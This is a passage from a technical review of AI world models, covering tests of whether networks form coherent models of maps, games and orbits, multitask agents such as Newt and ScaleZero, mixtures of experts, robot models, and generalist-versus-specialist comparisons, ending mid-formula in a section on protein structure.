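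They propose two better tests for worlds with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to exactly one next state. Let L(s) be the set of continuations a network allows after a history s, meaning those in which it gives every step a probability above 1%. If two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, L(s₁) should equal L(s₂). If they lead to different states, the two sets should differ exactly as the real world requires.

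The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and trained networks to predict each turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97% of the first network's routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

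The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Passes same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
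| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn would put at least one detour in roughly a third of them. About a third of the first network's routes failed, so by this rough calculation a single detour usually made a route fail.

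Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. The result had streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional slips by a network with a good map therefore do not fully explain its mistakes.

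The same-place test is strict, however. A pair of histories fails if the network allows even one continuation after the first that it does not allow after the second, no matter how unimportant the difference. The third network failed on half the pairs, but its routes still reached their destinations when one turn in ten was random.

The table also shows what each design can miss. A probe could identify the current intersection in all three networks at least 91% of the time, but this gave little warning that the performance of two of them would collapse after a wrong turn. The results do not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem assumes competence at long sequences of goals and these networks had learned only to reach a single destination from a starting point.

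Varied training data also made a large difference in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li's team had trained. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as moves were forced. Good players and sensible drivers avoid most possible positions, so records of what they do have large gaps. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get a general model from recordings of ordinary human activity, most of which is competent and repetitive.

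The 2024 paper also tested language models. GPT-4 solved all of a set of puzzles about seating three people, but passed the same-state test only 21% of the time when the clues left several seatings open. This result is dated, because three people can sit in only six ways, and newer models that reason at length before answering could list all six and rule out those that don't fit the clues.

### Orbits without gravity

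An agent with a good world model should be able to use it for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else:

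F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and on the distance r between them, and G is a constant.

The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted orbits in new systems very accurately. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

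They then trained the network further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different law in the predicted forces for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the forces predicted by a very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

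Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe measures what a network tends to assume when it has few examples. For Othello, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this 100 times with new labels. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70, no better than an untrained network put through the same procedure.

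The network tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. A network of this type has access to the whole list of moves before each prediction, so it may never need to work out more of the board than the next move requires. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, this one seems to have learned a model that suits one purpose.

But the network's partial knowledge of the board seemed useful for other purposes. When the researchers trained it to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a previously untrained network given the same training.

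OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must have read Newton's law of gravitation many times, but most of their answers were poor in a small test of applying it. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at about ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force is a constant divided by the squared distance, and a single example is enough to find the constant. With just five solar systems, the test was only suggestive, and all three models are now several generations old. Still, the test shows that a model can contain a law as text and fail to apply it to a table of numbers.

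### Ellipses or forces

Within a year, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They traced part of the failure to how the first team had encoded the positions. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was too distorted for it to calculate distances accurately.

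Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins. Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions a network received, and used linear probes to look for quantities describing the shape of the ellipse and the force. The figures below are the share of the variation that the best probe explained.

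| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. It calculated a quantity very close to Newton's gravitational force when it was given only two positions.

This overtakes the broadest reading of the 2025 result, that such networks can't learn the physics of orbits. It is a weaker defence of general networks than it appears. For short time steps Δt, the next position of a planet is approximately

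r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a

where a is the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network that receives only r(t) and r(t − Δt) must supply the last term itself, so the design almost guarantees that a probe will find the force.

The suns in the new data also all have the same mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the mass of its sun, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted the orbits in the original experiment, where the masses varied. The new evidence comes from probes, whereas the original criticism was that the network could not apply its knowledge to a new task.

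The researchers could choose that limit only because they knew that Newton's laws need just two positions, which supports Wolpert and Macready's point that someone has to build in the right structure. When given the long history, the network found Kepler's ellipses, and its predictions were more accurate than the Newtonian version's because ellipses are less sensitive to noise. A network can therefore fail a test for one world model while containing a different, coherent one, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

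In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulations of simple shapes that moved and collided according to the laws of mechanics. The models performed almost perfectly on speeds and sizes within the range of their training, but failed outside it. In unfamiliar cases they reproduced the most similar training example, with similarity depending first on colour, then on size, speed and shape. If a model had seen only red balls and blue squares, a blue ball might turn into a square as it moved.

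Commercial models now produce videos with far more convincing physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 generates videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs in which the ball's motion is consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But videos of bouncing basketballs are common online, so a model that imitates the nearest example should also do well on this test. Kang's team could rule out that explanation only because they controlled everything their models had seen.

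### Do large networks converge?

If every sufficiently good network ended up with the same internal description of the world, that would be a strong argument for a general model. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's ideal forms. As vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between two items in increasingly similar ways, even though one type learns from images and the other from text.

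One way to compare the representations of a vision model and a language model is to give the first a set of photographs and the second their captions, then check how many nearest neighbours each item shares across the two models. The neighbourhoods overlap if, for example, the photograph of a kettle is close to those of teapots and mugs in the vision model, and its caption is close to theirs in the language model. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items.

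In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that size alone can inflate such scores. For two unrelated networks, the expected overlap of k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. The chance level of CKA is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of activations per item, so wider networks score higher even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers allow 288 comparisons, any of which could score highly by chance, and deeper networks allow more.

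The correction shuffles the items, so that the kettle's photograph is paired with some other caption, and repeats the calculation many times. Only similarity above the level of the shuffled scores counts. After this correction, the growing similarity on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The overlap of neighbourhoods remained, although the distances between neighbours did not match. On this evidence, networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, such as kettles and teapots, but not in their overall arrangement of the world.

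Even this result is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

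*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar to each other (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity between trained models therefore seems to come from their shared architecture, though CKA is one of the measures that Gröger's team found unreliable. The remaining convergence was mostly in how the models processed the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

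These comparisons have a more basic limitation for an agent that has to plan, because most of them concern how networks arrange fixed items such as photographs and sentences. Two networks could both represent kettles as similar to teapots but make opposite predictions about what happens when someone presses the kettle's switch. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to models that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored.

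### The case that representations are fractured

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that the internal representations of trained networks are much worse than their outputs. They think standard training tends to split what should be one piece of knowledge into several disconnected copies and to entangle each copy with unrelated knowledge. They call this a fractured entangled representation.

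Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained others in the standard way to draw the same pictures. Although the two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures, they responded differently when the researchers changed the numbers inside them. Changing one number in an evolved network might open the skull's mouth without changing the rest of the face, while similar changes in a trained network distorted the whole picture in ways that made no sense.

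This shows that a network can produce good output without well-organised internal representations. However, a network that draws one skull is very different from a model trained on much of the internet. Learning a single picture hardly requires a network to represent the mouth separately from the face, but training on many skulls with open and closed mouths might lead it to do so.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) warns that two representations can give the same answers on everything in the training data and still disagree about what would happen if someone intervened. The Manhattan networks behaved much like this, giving excellent routes until the experimenters overrode some of their turns. The orbit network did too, with a separate law of gravity for each sample.

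Networks can converge and still be fractured, because the overlap of neighbourhoods depends on which items a network treats as similar, while fracture concerns how the network calculates its answers. For example, two networks could both treat a kettle as similar to a teapot, even if each did so through a jumble of separate calculations.

### One model, many models or a mixture

For large language models, a mixture of shared and specialised knowledge fits the evidence best. The work on Claude found concepts that the model uses across several languages and many kinds of question, which would be hard to explain if it were a collection of entirely separate local models. But these shared concepts make up only a small part of the network, and much of the knowledge they draw on appears to lie in more specialised parts. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of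 Thoughts*, go further, arguing that standard language models fail to form globally consistent representations of the things they describe. The shared concepts in Claude are evidence against the most extreme version of that claim, although a model that uses one concept of France in many questions can still give inconsistent answers.

The smaller networks are harder to classify. The Othello network trained on random games came close to having one coherent model of the game, at least for predicting moves. The networks trained on shortest taxi routes look more like collections of local patterns. The architectures were similar but the training data differed, so this kind of network does not seem bound to learn a fragmented model.

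The coherence experiments test a general method, but they show little about whether broad training helps or harms, because nearly all of them used networks trained on a single domain. A network that learned Manhattan's streets badly from taxi routes might have learned them better or worse if its training had also included maps, photographs and conversations about traffic, and an experiment on taxi routes alone can't show which.

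A better test would change one concept and follow the effects across domains. An experimenter could insert the pattern for a blown fuse into the household robot's network and see whether it predicts cold water when making tea and also looks for a new fuse when planning a repair. If only the prediction or only the plan changed, the robot would have two local models that happened to use the same word. The swaps that Gurnee and colleagues made possible are close to this test, but so far mainly for concepts that a single word can name, and much of what a robot needs to know about kettles has no name.

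## One trained model for many games, robots and simulated worlds

Some agents have learned hundreds of games and robot tasks at once, unlike the networks that learned only Othello or taxi routes. A few researchers have compared such agents with others trained on one task at a time.

### Planning in a model and practising in one

Such an agent usually builds its world model from records of its own experience. Each record contains an observation o, an action a, a reward and the next observation o′. An encoder h compresses the observation into a list of numbers, the latent state z = h(o). A dynamics network d takes the latent state and the action and predicts the next latent state, and other parts of the network predict the reward and the value of the state. A typical training procedure adjusts all of these together to reduce

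‖d(z, a) − h(o′)‖² + reward error + value error

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the real next observation.

The agent can then plan each time it acts, as the tea-making robot did when it compared sequences of actions. It can also practise inside the model beforehand. Starting from a remembered situation, its policy chooses a series of actions, the model predicts the results, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. Planning requires computation at every decision, while with practice most of the computation happens during training. In both cases errors build up as each prediction feeds into the next, so designers usually keep the predicted sequences short.

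Some inaccuracies in a model can even make practice easier. When a robot's hand hits a table, its motion changes abruptly, so it is hard to calculate the effect of a slightly different action. *PWM*, a 2025 conference paper on world models shared by several tasks, reports that a well-regularised model can be smoother than the real dynamics. This helps methods that follow gradients, the directions in which small changes to the parameters improve the result.

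### One method or one network

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) plans with a learned model. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without having the rules programmed into that model, and it also played 57 Atari video games. The model predicts only the reward, the value of a position, and the moves that the search is likely to favour. Its latent state does not have to correspond to a board that a person would recognise, which is why Grimm and colleagues saw MuZero as an example of value equivalence. A model fitted so closely to the values of one game is of little use in another, and DeepMind trained a new network for each game.

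DreamerV3 (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned more than 150 tasks through practice, using the same settings for all of them. It collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Previously, engineers had to adjust such programs for each new task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into only 6.9. This makes the method unusually general, but each task still had a separate network and world model.

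Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, was a single network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It learned by imitating recordings, mostly of specialist agents, and reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. It was a policy with no explicit world model. When DeepMind trained the same kind of network on Atari alone, it reached human level on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato.

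The planning agent in *TD-MPC2* (2023) uses the same world model, as well as the same policy, for every task. Each task has its own list of numbers, called a task embedding, which every part of the network receives along with the observation. This lets the network use what similar tasks have in common and still distinguish between them. Robots with fewer joints leave some action slots empty, and a mask stops these from affecting training. The largest version, with 317 million parameters, averaged about 71 out of 100 across 80 tasks. A version with one million parameters averaged 16, but one with 48 million averaged 68.

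*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended this design to 200 tasks with an agent called Newt.

| System | Tasks | What the tasks share | Use of a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 3 board games, 57 Atari games | The method | Plans with it |
| DreamerV3 | More than 150 | The method and its settings | Practises in it |
| Gato | 604 | One network | None explicit |
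| TD-MPC2 | 80 | One network | Plans with it |
| Newt | 200 | One network | Plans with it |

### Two hundred tasks at once

Newt's tasks come from ten families, including walking robots, robot arms, Atari games and new arcade-style games. Each task has an instruction in English, such as one to push a football to a goal, and 10 to 40 demonstrations. Newt first learns from the demonstrations and then practises all 200 tasks in the same period, for 100 million steps in total. (A step is one action and its result.)

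Newt scored higher on average than three other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same tasks. It did much better on some families of robot tasks and on the new arcade games. On Atari and two other families, it was often no better than a network that only copied the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these tasks have too little in common, since many Atari games share only the controls.

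The demonstrations came from 200 specialist agents, one per task, each trained for five million steps. Newt had half a million steps per task, and half of the data in every training update came from the specialists' demonstrations. Comparing final scores would therefore be unfair to Newt, but Newt could not have learned this way without the trained specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues could reasonably point out that this generalist started from what 200 specialists had already learned.

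Larger networks and larger batches of data clearly helped Newt, up to a point. Earlier experiments on single tasks had found only small benefits from larger networks, so Hansen and colleagues suggest that the best network size grows with the number of tasks.

They then tested Newt on 20 tasks it had never practised, some with unfamiliar robot bodies. Without further training, its average score was 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained copy. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, it scored 0.868, while an agent trained from scratch scored 0.480. This is good evidence of transfer, because both had the same practice on the new task and neither received demonstrations of it. Newt is still only in the middle of the scale of generality, since it usually needs an amount of practice that would be inconvenient with a household robot.

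Newt's success on tasks it had not practised depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In six tasks that required pushing an unfamiliar object, it succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the object correctly and 21% of the time when the instruction called it a cube, a word from its training. In tasks that required picking up an object, the false name reduced its success from 10.5% to zero. Newt was trained with only one fixed instruction for each of 200 tasks, which was too little language for it to learn how a new noun should change its actions.

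Another test shows that Newt had learned something about how its environments behave. Hansen and colleagues had it plan up to 48 steps ahead and carry out the whole plan without new observations, although it had trained on predictions only three steps long. In most of the eight tasks they tried, it did nearly as well as when it received a new observation after every step.

### Whether the shared model has to plan

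Newt's success may not have been due to planning. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent called MR.Q. It learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the task is about to end, but uses these predictions only to train its encoder. An ordinary policy then chooses actions from the encoder's output, without planning.

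On the full set of 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt, scoring 0.11 against 0.08 after two million steps, although both finished with similar scores. MR.Q also needed less computing time. On 28 new tasks, MR.Q started at 0.13 and Newt at 0.09. After 200,000 steps of practice on each task, MR.Q had reached 0.62 and Newt 0.55, and MR.Q was ahead on 17 of the 28.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a world model is the representation an agent acquires by learning one. Their own control experiment, in which they removed the encoder and the predictions and gave the policy the raw measurements and the instruction, complicates this conclusion. This simpler agent did worse than MR.Q in three of four families of tasks, but it matched or beat Newt in all four. The raw measurements were already short lists of positions and speeds, so an encoder may have had little to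 add. The difference could also come from other details of the two training methods.

Most of these comparisons used 10 million steps, a tenth of what Hansen and colleagues had given Newt. This probably explains some of the difference between Newt's scores on new tasks, which were 0.868 after 100,000 steps in one paper and 0.48 in the other, although the tasks also differed. Most of the tasks are also short. A policy without planning may do well when it can practise each new task thousands of times, but still be at a disadvantage when a family asks it to do something once.

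The result fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, under which a competent agent must contain a model but need not plan with it. One broad model may therefore be useful because it organises what the agent knows during training, even if the agent never consults it while carrying out a task.

### How tasks interfere

Related tasks can share data. *LIMT* (2024) gives the example of a robot that opens drawers and cupboards, where much of what it learns from one task applies to the other. The negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about can also occur with only two tasks.

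Suppose a robot has one adjustable number, its grip force w. An egg needs a force of 2 and a tight jar lid needs a force of 10, and the error on each task is the square of the difference between w and the force needed. A robot trained on either task alone reaches an error of zero. A robot trained equally on both settles at w = 6, where the gradients of the two errors, 2 × (6 − 2) = 8 and 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, cancel out. Its error is then 16 on each task, because it grips hard enough to break the egg but not hard enough to open the jar.

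Alternating between the tasks doesn't help. If the robot starts with the right grip for eggs, one training step on lids with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w from 2 to 3.6, and the error on eggs rises from 0 to 2.56. When tasks are more similar, learning one can help with the other. A paper cup needs a force of 3, so a robot that has learned to hold eggs starts with an error of 1, while a robot that starts from zero has an error of 9.

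The conflict disappears if the robot knows which task it is doing and has a second number to adjust. Let the grip be w + vt, where t is 0 for eggs and 1 for lids. Then w = 2 and v = 8 suit both tasks, giving a grip of 2 for eggs and 10 for lids. Newt's instructions serve the same purpose as t. They raised its average score from 0.371 to 0.438 and helped most where the robot's observations do not show which object it should move.

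The extra number v is a small example of capacity. Each new conflict needs more such numbers, so training a network of fixed size eventually involves a compromise, which tends to favour the tasks with the most data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduces a 427-hour video dataset that extends Newt's benchmark to 210 tasks. The dataset has 260 episodes for each of its 200 training tasks, but an episode lasts 25 steps in some robot-arm tasks and up to 1,000 in Atari games. Unless researchers correct for this, an Atari game can have 40 times as much influence on training as picking up a block.

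Some methods change the gradients instead of the network. Gradient surgery, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's. If the gradients for two tasks are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), they have opposite signs for the first parameter, and surgery replaces (3, 1) with (1, 2). A small step in that direction leaves the second task's error almost unchanged. But surgery can't make up for missing capacity. With only one parameter, as in the example of the eggs and lids, removing the opposing part leaves nothing, and training stops.

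*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) provides the best direct comparison of shared and separate world models in this group. It trained one network, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games and compared it with 26 networks trained on one game each. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. This can happen when large gains on a few games outweigh losses on others. For example, if three specialists each score 1 on their own game and a shared network scores 0.8, 0.8 and 3 on the same games, the shared network has a higher mean even though it does worse on two of the three.

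The paper attributes the higher mean to knowledge, such as how objects move, that carries over from simple games to complex ones. It attributes the lower median mainly to a few games that are hard to explore or have unusual rules, and acknowledges that some interference remains. A few bad results usually move a median only slightly, so if the gap is large, the interference must affect more than a few games. Someone who wants one particular game played well might still prefer the specialist.

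### Experts inside one network

ScaleZero tries to limit interference with a mixture of experts. In this design, some layers of the network contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them to use. For an input x, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. To save computation, the router keeps only the highest weights and sets the rest to zero. If it gives four experts weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and keeps two, it rescales these to 0.625 and 0.375, and the other two experts do no work. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text.

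In the example of the eggs and jars, the router could send eggs to an expert with a grip of 2 and lids to an expert with a grip of 10. Training on lids would then not change the egg expert. Paper cups could also go to the egg expert, so learning would still carry over between similar tasks. Supporters of specialised systems can see this as specialisation returning inside general models, which Goldfeder and colleagues allow for.

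The evidence is mixed on whether real experts divide the work like this. In 2024 the French company Mistral examined its language model Mixtral and found no clear division by topic. The same experts handled biology and philosophy, and the router seemed to respond more to grammar and layout, such as the indentation in computer code. OLMoE, an open language model from the same year, had experts that were much more active on scientific papers or on code than on other text. Developers often discourage a strict division by adding a penalty during training if the router uses some experts too little, because idle experts waste memory.

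Even in OLMoE, an expert is a poor match for the usual idea of a specialist. It is one component of one layer and depends on the shared layers before and after it, which process all inputs, so nobody could remove the "code expert" and use it as a programming assistant. Mixtures of experts are better evidence that broad networks benefit from keeping some computation separate. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) takes this idea further by dividing a multitask agent's dynamics network into modules.

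### Robots that learn from other robots

Robots are a harder test than games because their data are scarce and their bodies differ. In 2023, more than 30 laboratories pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment project. A network trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often than a laboratory's own method where the laboratory had little data, but it did worse than a network trained only on the laboratory's own recordings where those were plentiful. A much larger network trained on the pooled recordings did better than both. Competition for capacity would produce this pattern, which suggests that some negative transfer occurs because networks are too small.

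V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned mostly from ordinary video. It trained on more than a million hours of video by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of each clip. Meta then froze the encoder and used fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network that predicts how a robot arm's actions change the latent state. To have the robot pick up a cup, a user gives it a photograph of the desired result. The robot uses the model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then begins the sequence whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the photograph.

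The robot arms worked in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. This is strong evidence that learning from observation can reduce the amount of robot data a model needs. However, the tasks were short, and for the longer ones the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning.

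Newer robot models predict video and actions together. Zhu calls these world-action models and explains that one joint distribution over actions and future observations contains several useful predictions, including what will happen after a given action and which action will lead to a desired outcome. The model can therefore learn how scenes change even from videos without recorded actions.

NVIDIA's DreamZero (2026) is a 14-billion-parameter model of this kind, built from a video generator. Its developers report that it did more than twice as well on new tasks and in new surroundings as leading robot models that predict only actions. Ten to twenty minutes of video of people or other robots doing a task improved its results on unseen tasks by over 40%, and it adapted to a new robot after about 30 minutes of that robot's data. These results show knowledge transferring between bodies with very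 little data, which was much less clear in 2023. However, they come from the developers' own tests, and the improvements are relative, so they don't show that the robot is reliable.

### Simulated worlds

If a model could simulate any environment and its response to an agent's actions, agents could practise any task in it. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, comes closest in the variety of environments it can simulate. It turns a written description into a world that a user or an agent can explore at 24 frames per second. DeepMind has disclosed little about the training data. The worlds remain consistent for a few minutes, and details can stay the same for about a minute after they go out of view. A robot could therefore practise filling a kettle in a simulated kitchen, but the kettle might have changed shape if the robot returned ten minutes later.

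DeepMind has shown that its game-playing agents can follow instructions in worlds that Genie 3 has just generated, so skills from games carry over to generated worlds. It is harder to find evidence that practice in a broad generated world makes an agent better somewhere else.

Dreamer 4 (2025), a narrower system by Hafner and colleagues, provides that evidence. It learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its agent practised only inside this model, then collected diamonds in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but it did better than agents that had only imitated the recordings. The model could also learn most of what it needed about the effects of actions from 100 hours of video labelled with the players' actions, with no such labels on the rest.

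*The General Purpose World Model Labs*, a 2026 commentary from This Week in Robotic Learning, reports a similar pattern in industry, where specialised models such as the driving simulators of Wayve, Tesla and Waymo are proving more valuable so far. It adds that robotics companies still mostly use hand-built simulators. Adoption is weak evidence about what is possible, since a company buys whatever solves its present problem. The commentary also notes that Waymo uses Genie 3, a broad simulator. If such a simulator proves a good starting point for a driving simulator, part of the specialised product's value will come from the general one.

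### The critique by Xing and colleagues

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this work has the wrong aim. They think a world model should simulate all the possibilities an agent might act on, including social and mental ones, and that the field has concentrated on generating attractive video. A video generator that produces one fixed sequence does not let an agent compare actions. Game simulators run for minutes, while a playing session lasts hours, and driving simulators depend on sensors and data specific to driving. They also doubt that V-JEPA 2's ability to move objects with a robot arm shows it could handle making breakfast.

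Xing and colleagues mainly criticise Yann LeCun's design for world models, on which V-JEPA 2 is based. LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, compared with about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes in the text used to train a language model. Xing and colleagues reply that video is highly repetitive, while language is a compressed record of human experience, including things a camera can't record directly, such as regret and justice. They want a model to learn from both. That seems right for a household robot, which could learn how to pour from a kettle by watching video and which fuse the kettle takes by reading its manual.

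They also defend discrete symbols, such as words, against LeCun's preference for continuous numbers. Symbols can represent continuous measurements to any chosen precision, and lengthening the sequence is more efficient than enlarging the vocabulary. Using a single symbol to record three measurements, each with 1,000 levels, would require a vocabulary of a billion symbols, but a sequence of nine decimal digits can record the same information. This shows that symbols can preserve the information, but not whether a network can reason more easily with them.

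Their sharpest objection concerns training by predicting latent states. If the encoder turns every observation into the same number c, and the dynamics network always predicts c, then

‖d(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖ = ‖c − c‖ = 0

A model that encodes every observation as the same constant can predict its own encodings perfectly while containing no information about the world. Xing and colleagues propose adding a decoder that must reconstruct the next observation, since a constant can't match two different observations. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the latent error is never much larger than the reconstruction error, so a model can have a low latent error and a high reconstruction error.

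The proof shows that an empty solution exists, but not that training finds it. Newt avoids it partly by blocking one way training could make the encoder's outputs identical, and partly by also predicting rewards and values. V-JEPA 2 also has safeguards, and its robots could not have picked up cups with an empty model. An agent does not always need to reconstruct what it sees, since a value-equivalent model can ignore the pattern on the kitchen tiles. The objection is stronger for a model meant to serve purposes nobody has thought of yet, because its designers cannot know which details are safe to lose.

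Xing and colleagues prefer that agents use the world model to practise rather than to plan. A planner has to repeat its simulations at every step and typically looks no more than 20 steps ahead, while an agent that has practised can act immediately. Their proposed model, PAN (for "physical, agentic and nested"), would learn from every kind of data, combine words with continuous numbers, and make predictions at several levels of detail, with a language model handling the more abstract levels. Agents would then train on simulated experience using reinforcement learning.

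Their group released a working version in November 2025. It combines a video generator with a language model that can process images, and it learned from videos with written descriptions of what happens in them. A user or an agent describes an action in ordinary English, and the system generates a video of the result. In the developers' tests, it correctly carried out about 70% of instructions for an agent's actions, but only 47% of instructions for changing the surroundings. It scored 64% for consistency over a long series of actions.

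The developers also let an agent based on one of OpenAI's language models use PAN to preview its options, and PAN predicted the result of a step correctly 56% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would predict all five steps of a five-step plan correctly about once in eighteen attempts. These tests evaluate PAN as a simulator. To test whether it can train agents, as Xing and colleagues intend, someone would have to repeat the Dreamer 4 experiment with it, letting a robot practise in simulated kitchens and then testing it with a real kettle.

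## Specialist and general-purpose systems on the same tasks

The ScaleZero team trained both the general network and the 26 specialists it was compared with. Researchers more often compare an existing specialist with an existing general system on the same tasks, and the two tend to differ in much more than breadth.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of a specialist against a general-purpose system would give both the same data, computing power and tools, and would use systems built at the same time. Almost no published comparison meets all four conditions, and any of these differences could explain the result. Suppose a purpose-built kettle repairer and a general household robot try to mend the same ten broken kettles, and the repairer mends more. It may have won because it practised on 10,000 kettles and the household robot on 50, because it has a larger computer, or because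 it carries an electrical meter. If the household robot wins, it may be because it was built two years later.

It also matters which part of the system is specialised. Developers of language-model agents can train the model on a narrow set of tasks, or leave it unchanged and specialise the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, make much the same distinction between general methods, which they call frameworks, and general agents. For example, an agent tuned on one airline's booking site counts as general only if it also works on another airline's site with different menus and prices. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers claim generality for very different ranges of tasks, from picking up objects in several rooms to using travel and shopping websites.

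### Proteins

AlphaFold, Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It first looks up related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably in contact in the folded protein. A network uses such clues to predict the coordinates of the atoms, often about as accurately as a laboratory experiment.

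Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to do the same job without tools. Each model had to write out the position of one carbon atom per amino acid for 180 proteins of up to 300 amino acids. The researchers scored the answers with the TM-score, which for a protein of L amino acids is

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

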